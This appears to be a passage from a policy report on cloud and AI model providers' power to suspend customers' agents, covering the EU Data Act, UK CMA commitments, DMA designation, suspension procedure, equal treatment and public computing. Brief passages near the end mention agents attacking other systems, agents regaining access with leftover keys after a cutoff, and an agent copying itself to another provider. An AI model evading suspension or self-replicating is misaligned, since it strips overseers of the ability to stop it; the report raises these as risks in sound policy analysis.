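*Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that waiving transfer fees has had almost no practical effect. It cites a report for the European Commission that put one-off transfer costs at less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. Customers spend more on reworking data, running two clouds during the move and duplicate software licences. Hogg and Bulla would rather tackle bundling, such as marketplace discounts that grow with each purchase, and they warn that early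 or exclusive access to AI models could become another form of it.

Their argument fits most agents, whose memory files are tiny. Transfer fees matter more to an owner who keeps a spare copy of a data-heavy agent on a second cloud. Copying a terabyte a day at 9 cents per gigabyte costs about $2,700 a month. The Data Act limits charges for this kind of parallel use to the provider's own costs, so it may help owners who want a backup more than those who want to leave.

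The Act was written with cloud services in mind. It probably covers a service like Anthropic's Managed Agents, which runs the harness and stores the agent's log, but it is less clear whether it covers plain access to a model. The Act lets providers withhold data about the internal workings of their service if exporting it would risk revealing trade secrets. The encrypted block that OpenAI's server uses to shorten a long Codex conversation might fall under that exception.

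The rules may also weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would relax some switching duties for custom-built services and smaller providers under older contracts. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

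### Voluntary changes in the UK

A cloud inquiry by the CMA, the UK's competition authority, recommended that the CMA consider designating AWS and Microsoft as having "strategic market status", which would have let it impose binding conduct requirements on them. On 25 March 2026, the CMA's board instead decided to accept voluntary changes from both companies and review progress after six months.

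According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), customers who switch now have 180 days to move their data free of charge, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, even if they leave only one service. This addresses two of Hogg and Bulla's complaints, that customers move slowly and that most want to move only part of what they have. Microsoft and AWS also agreed to write free switching and at-cost transfers between clouds into UK contracts, so customers can enforce these terms even though the CMA can't.

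AWS and Microsoft have also adopted the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to connect to tools and data, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. If an agent reaches its tools through a shared protocol, its owner has less to rebuild when moving to another provider. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, "at least to a degree".

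By October, AWS and Microsoft had started linking their data centres directly to those of rivals, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds, which matters for an AI agent because its credentials can be harder to move than its files. In November the CMA sent developers a questionnaire on the subject, according to *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (EconoTimes, 2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and could still open a formal investigation.

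Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud inquiry, called this approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", but Simon Hansford of the small cloud provider Civo warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce, The Stack reported. The CMA wrote in March that the commitments' effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

The CMA found no material progress on a third problem from its inquiry, the price of Microsoft's software on rival clouds. Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges its own Azure customers. This can make an agent that needs a Microsoft database more expensive to run on AWS. In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. It wants to examine these licences early on, and also whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's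 Copilot. Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made AWS and Azure the first cloud services covered by the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest digital platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two have led the market for nearly two decades, and proprietary features make it hard for businesses to switch. The Commission added that heavy investment in AI reinforces this dependence.

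The DMA normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud providers had avoided the DMA because they mostly sell to companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission used a separate power to designate companies that fall short of these thresholds.

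Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. Kirkwood identifies two rules that clearly suit the cloud. The companies may not hinder users from switching between software offered through their clouds, and they must let users move their data continuously and in real time. Continuous copying would help an agent's owner more than a right to leave, because a recent copy of the data would already be elsewhere if the account were suspended.

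Another DMA rule bars gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them. This addresses a risk Anthropic described to its investors, who were told that hyperscalers might learn from its operations. But lawmakers wrote few of the DMA's other rules with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits such services.

*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court. Microsoft objected that regulators had ignored Google Cloud's growing power. The designation leaves out Google, which was behind most of the mistaken suspensions described earlier and whose cloud customers have the best-known complaints. Including Google would not have helped those customers much, since neither of these rules deals with suspensions.

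### Fair procedure for suspensions

A fair procedure would give a customer notice when there is time, specific reasons, an appeal to someone who did not make the decision, and a chance to retrieve data. It would also limit the penalty to the service where the problem arose. Existing EU laws contain most of these protections, but they were designed for websites and online marketplaces and only partly cover providers of computing and models.

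| EU rule | What the customer gets | Does it cover cloud providers? | Does it cover model providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, statement of reasons | The facts, the rule broken and whether software made the decision, no later than the suspension | Yes, if the suspension is over illegal or forbidden content | Unclear, except where they host customers' material |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | An appeal that qualified staff supervise, and access to an outside dispute body | Generally not, because it applies to platforms that publish material | Perhaps for a public store of agents |
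| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Reasons for a suspension, and usually 30 days' notice before termination | Not for renting out machines | Perhaps for a store where businesses sell to consumers |
| Data Act, unfair terms | Grounds to challenge imposed terms that allow termination at unreasonably short notice | Yes, for terms about data | Yes, for terms about data |

The rule on statements of reasons is the most useful of these to an agent's owner, but it is limited. If a cloud provider suspended a European hosting company because one of the company's customers was mining cryptocurrency, the provider would have to give reasons only if the mining program counted as content that broke the provider's terms. It would not have to give reasons for a suspension over an unpaid bill. An explanation would not have shortened Railway's eight-hour outage, although it might have helped Railway point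 out Google's mistake.

The dispute bodies are too slow to help a running agent, because they have 90 days to decide an ordinary case and up to 180 for a complex one. Their decisions also do not bind the company. The Commission has proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus.

The rules on closing bank accounts are a closer model for limits on cutting off computing. Since April 2026, British banks have generally had to give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, and explain why, though they can act faster if they suspect serious crime. A similar rule for providers, if it also covered reductions in supply, would have given Windsurf three months to find other suppliers instead of less than a week.

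Some providers' terms already include parts of this procedure. Google now limits penalties for misusing Antigravity to Antigravity, and Microsoft promises to suspend no more of a service than it needs to. A law could require every provider to suspend only the smallest unit that contains the problem, such as one project or one machine. Under such a law, the small organisation that tested OpenClaw for two hours would have lost only its test server and kept its databases.

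The right to retrieve data also needs fewer exceptions. AWS promises customers 30 days to retrieve their data after termination, but not when it terminates them for cause, which is when they are most likely to need that time. A rule could require read-only access even then, unless the data is illegal or a thief may control the account.

These rights would have little force if a breach cost the provider nothing. The firm in the earlier example, which lost $100,000 during a mistaken suspension, could recover at most the $3,000 it had paid in fees. Higher damages for ignoring the procedure would give providers a reason to follow it without making them pay for every honest mistake.

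### Equal treatment of outside agents

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents by whose interests they serve. A platform agent belongs to a company that also runs a search engine, a shop or another service that people depend on. When it books a hotel, it may favour hotels that pay the company, and it gives the company a detailed record of what its user wants. An agent advocate is under its user's control and looks for the best room for that user.

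Proposals to limit providers' power include public access to computing and to capable models that no platform owns, shared standards for interoperability and safety, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competing agents. Their proponents expect platform agents to win by default, because the companies that own those agents can disadvantage outside ones.

An equal-treatment rule would have to settle disputes like OpenClaw's with Anthropic. Anthropic argued partly that outside harnesses cost more to serve, and in the earlier example an agent's tokens cost about three times as much without caching. A rule could let Anthropic draw down such an agent's subscription allowance three times as fast, but forbid Anthropic to exclude it. Anthropic could then recover its costs, and a well-designed outside harness would get the same terms as Claude Code.

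Such a rule would be a mild version of common carriage, the duty of railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* for applying this tradition to AI. They also consider separating companies that own infrastructure from those that sell services built on it. Under that separation, AWS could not sell its own models alongside Anthropic's.

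American law currently gives little support to treating cloud providers as common carriers. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down rules that would have treated broadband companies that way, and cloud providers resemble telephone companies even less than broadband companies do. In 2024 the Supreme Court wrote that social networks exercise a form of free speech when they choose which posts to show. A company that rents out machines makes no comparable selection, so it would have a weaker claim to this protection. Model providers might have a stronger claim, since they shape what their models write.

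European competition law goes further when a company is dominant. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside developers may break the law by shutting one out, even if the developer could survive without access. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible, and it can charge a fair fee.

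In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that barred rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp while it investigated. WhatsApp is not a cloud or model provider, but many people use messaging apps to reach their agents. Both cases depended on the company's strength in its market. That reasoning would be harder to apply to Anthropic, because OpenClaw's users could switch to OpenAI.

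An equal-treatment rule would also have to specify whether providers must sell to competitors. Anthropic limited Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf. A strict common-carriage duty would forbid such limits. It would also require Anthropic to serve a rival that might use Claude's answers to train a copy of it, unless the rule made an exception for this practice, known as distillation.

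Even when an agent advocate is loyal to its user, if it calls a hosted model, the model provider can throttle it or change its instructions. This is why Kapoor and colleagues ask for public computing as well as market rules.

### Public computing programmes

Several governments fund computers for AI, but on a much smaller scale than the hyperscalers. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, or roughly $548 million a day. Most of that goes to AWS, though some pays for warehouses. The table shows how long Amazon would take to spend each programme's budget at that daily rate.

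| Programme | Money | Time for Amazon to spend as much | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), operations centre | Up to $35 million over five years | About an hour and a half | Researchers and teachers |
| NAIRR as its task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | Just under five days | Researchers and teachers |
| CalCompute, California | Depends on future state budgets | – | Researchers and the public, as planned |
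| EU AI Factories and supercomputers | About €10 billion, 2021–2027 | About three weeks | Researchers, start-ups and small firms |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund, planned | About six weeks | Developers of large models, and companies that run them |

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers time on government and donated machines. CalCompute comes from the same 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to report serious incidents. The law set up a group to design this public cloud and report by January 2027, but only if the state legislature funds the work.

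Most of these programmes support projects with an end date. A research team applies for a fixed amount of computing, waits for approval and puts its jobs in a queue. Many supercomputers stop each job after a day or two so that others get a turn. This suits training a model or running an experiment, but a harness that has to answer its owner's messages at any hour needs a machine that stays on. The EU's planned gigafactories would come closer to meeting this need, because they are meant to run models as well as train them. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, so five would have about half a million. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, though the gigafactories' chips would be faster than H100s.

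A public service for agents could be useful without being as large as Amazon's. The NAIRR proposal would cost about $433 million a year. At the rent given earlier, that would pay for about 1,300 machines that can run Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models. If each machine served 35 busy agents, the programme could support around 45,000 agents. That is too few to serve the general public, but enough to give hospitals, charities and local governments a fallback if their provider cut them off.

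Public computing also moves override power to the government, which owners might trust less than a company. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in a dispute over contract terms, and a government that ran its own cloud could remove agents it disliked. American citizens would have protections that customers of a private cloud lack, because the Constitution forbids the government to punish people for their opinions and often requires it to give them a hearing. A court could enforce these protections, but the agent would probably be offline for weeks first.

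### Objections from providers

Providers object that some of these duties would make their services less safe. A spammer who learns that sending 10,000 emails an hour triggered a suspension will send 9,000 from the next account. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a detection system, but Google could still have told the organisation that tested OpenClaw which project had broken which rule. A reviewer bound to secrecy could see the full evidence.

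Equal-treatment rules are harder to apply when capacity is short, because a provider that has run out of chips has to turn some customers away even if it has a duty to serve everybody. If Anthropic had been forced to keep OpenClaw on its subscriptions at the old allowances, other subscribers would have had to wait or pay more. But providers could publish their rationing rules in advance and apply them to their own agents as well.

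The remaining objection is that companies should be free to choose their customers. AWS warned in June 2026 that gatekeeper status could deter investment in Europe, according to the headline of an article linked in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026). There is also a moral argument for this freedom, since a duty to serve all lawful customers might have prevented Microsoft from cutting off the Israeli unit that stored recordings of Palestinians' calls. The objection is strongest for small hosts, which face many competitors and have few lawyers. It is weaker for AWS and Microsoft in the UK, where each may have up to 40% of customer spending.

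### Can providers act quickly and still be fair?

A duty to keep serving customers can slow an emergency cut-off. If a provider had to give 24 hours' notice before every suspension, an agent that was breaking into other companies' computers could continue for a day after the provider detected it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a day's delay could have covered about a third of it.

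Providers can avoid this delay by suspending the agent at once and having someone outside the company review the decision soon afterwards. Courts work this way in urgent cases. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

How fast the review has to be depends on the harm on each side. Take the earlier detector, which flagged 950 abusers and 999 innocent customers. Let each abuser cause damage *a* per hour while active, and let each innocent customer lose *i* per hour while suspended. With *N* hours' notice, the abusers do 950 × N × a of damage. With immediate suspension and a review after *R* hours, innocent customers lose 999 × R × i. Suspending first does less harm if

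a / i > 1.05 × R / N

This assumes that reviewers always reach the right answer and that innocent customers clear their names within the notice period. If the alternative is 24 hours' notice, the condition becomes:

| Time until review | How harmful an abuser must be, per hour, compared with an innocent customer's loss |
|---|---|
| 6 days | At least 6.3 times |
| 1 day | At least 1.05 times |
| 4 hours | At least 0.18 times |

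If reviewing a suspension takes six days, immediate suspension is justified only against serious abuse, but if the review takes four hours, it is justified even when the average abuser does much less harm than the average mistaken suspension. A deadline for the review therefore protects innocent customers without delaying suspension.

Reviewing appeals quickly takes many people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. At 30 minutes each, they would take 1,100 hours a day, the work of about 140 full-time reviewers. Many of those appeals may come from people with throwaway accounts, so a scheme could start with paying businesses or require a deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds. It could also require the provider to restore service if the reviewer misses the deadline, unless a reviewer has confirmed signs of serious danger. Without that exception,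 an attacker could file thousands of appeals so that reviewers miss deadlines and the provider has to restore service.

Narrower suspensions would make a mistake less harmful in the meantime. A cloud provider could block a suspected agent's outgoing traffic but leave its disks intact, so that the agent can't attack anyone and its owner loses no data. A model provider could refuse requests from one key and leave the customer's other agents running. Either measure could miss an agent that has stolen other credentials, as OpenAI found when its agents regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. A provider that finds signs of this would have good reason to suspend the whole account.

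Reviewers would also have to decide what a suspended customer may take with them. A suspended criminal might invoke the right to switch and demand a copy of the agent's harness and memory, which would be enough to restart it elsewhere. Less urgent cases, such as a dispute over scraping, call for less caution. A sensible rule would release the data by default but let the provider withhold the agent's code and credentials until the review if it can show that the agent was doing serious harm.

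Easier switching could also help an agent copy itself to another provider, because it could use the same standards and migration tools as an honest owner. The added risk is probably small, since such an agent could already move with ordinary open-source software. It would still need a host willing to take it, and the switching rules do not require any cloud provider to accept a new customer.
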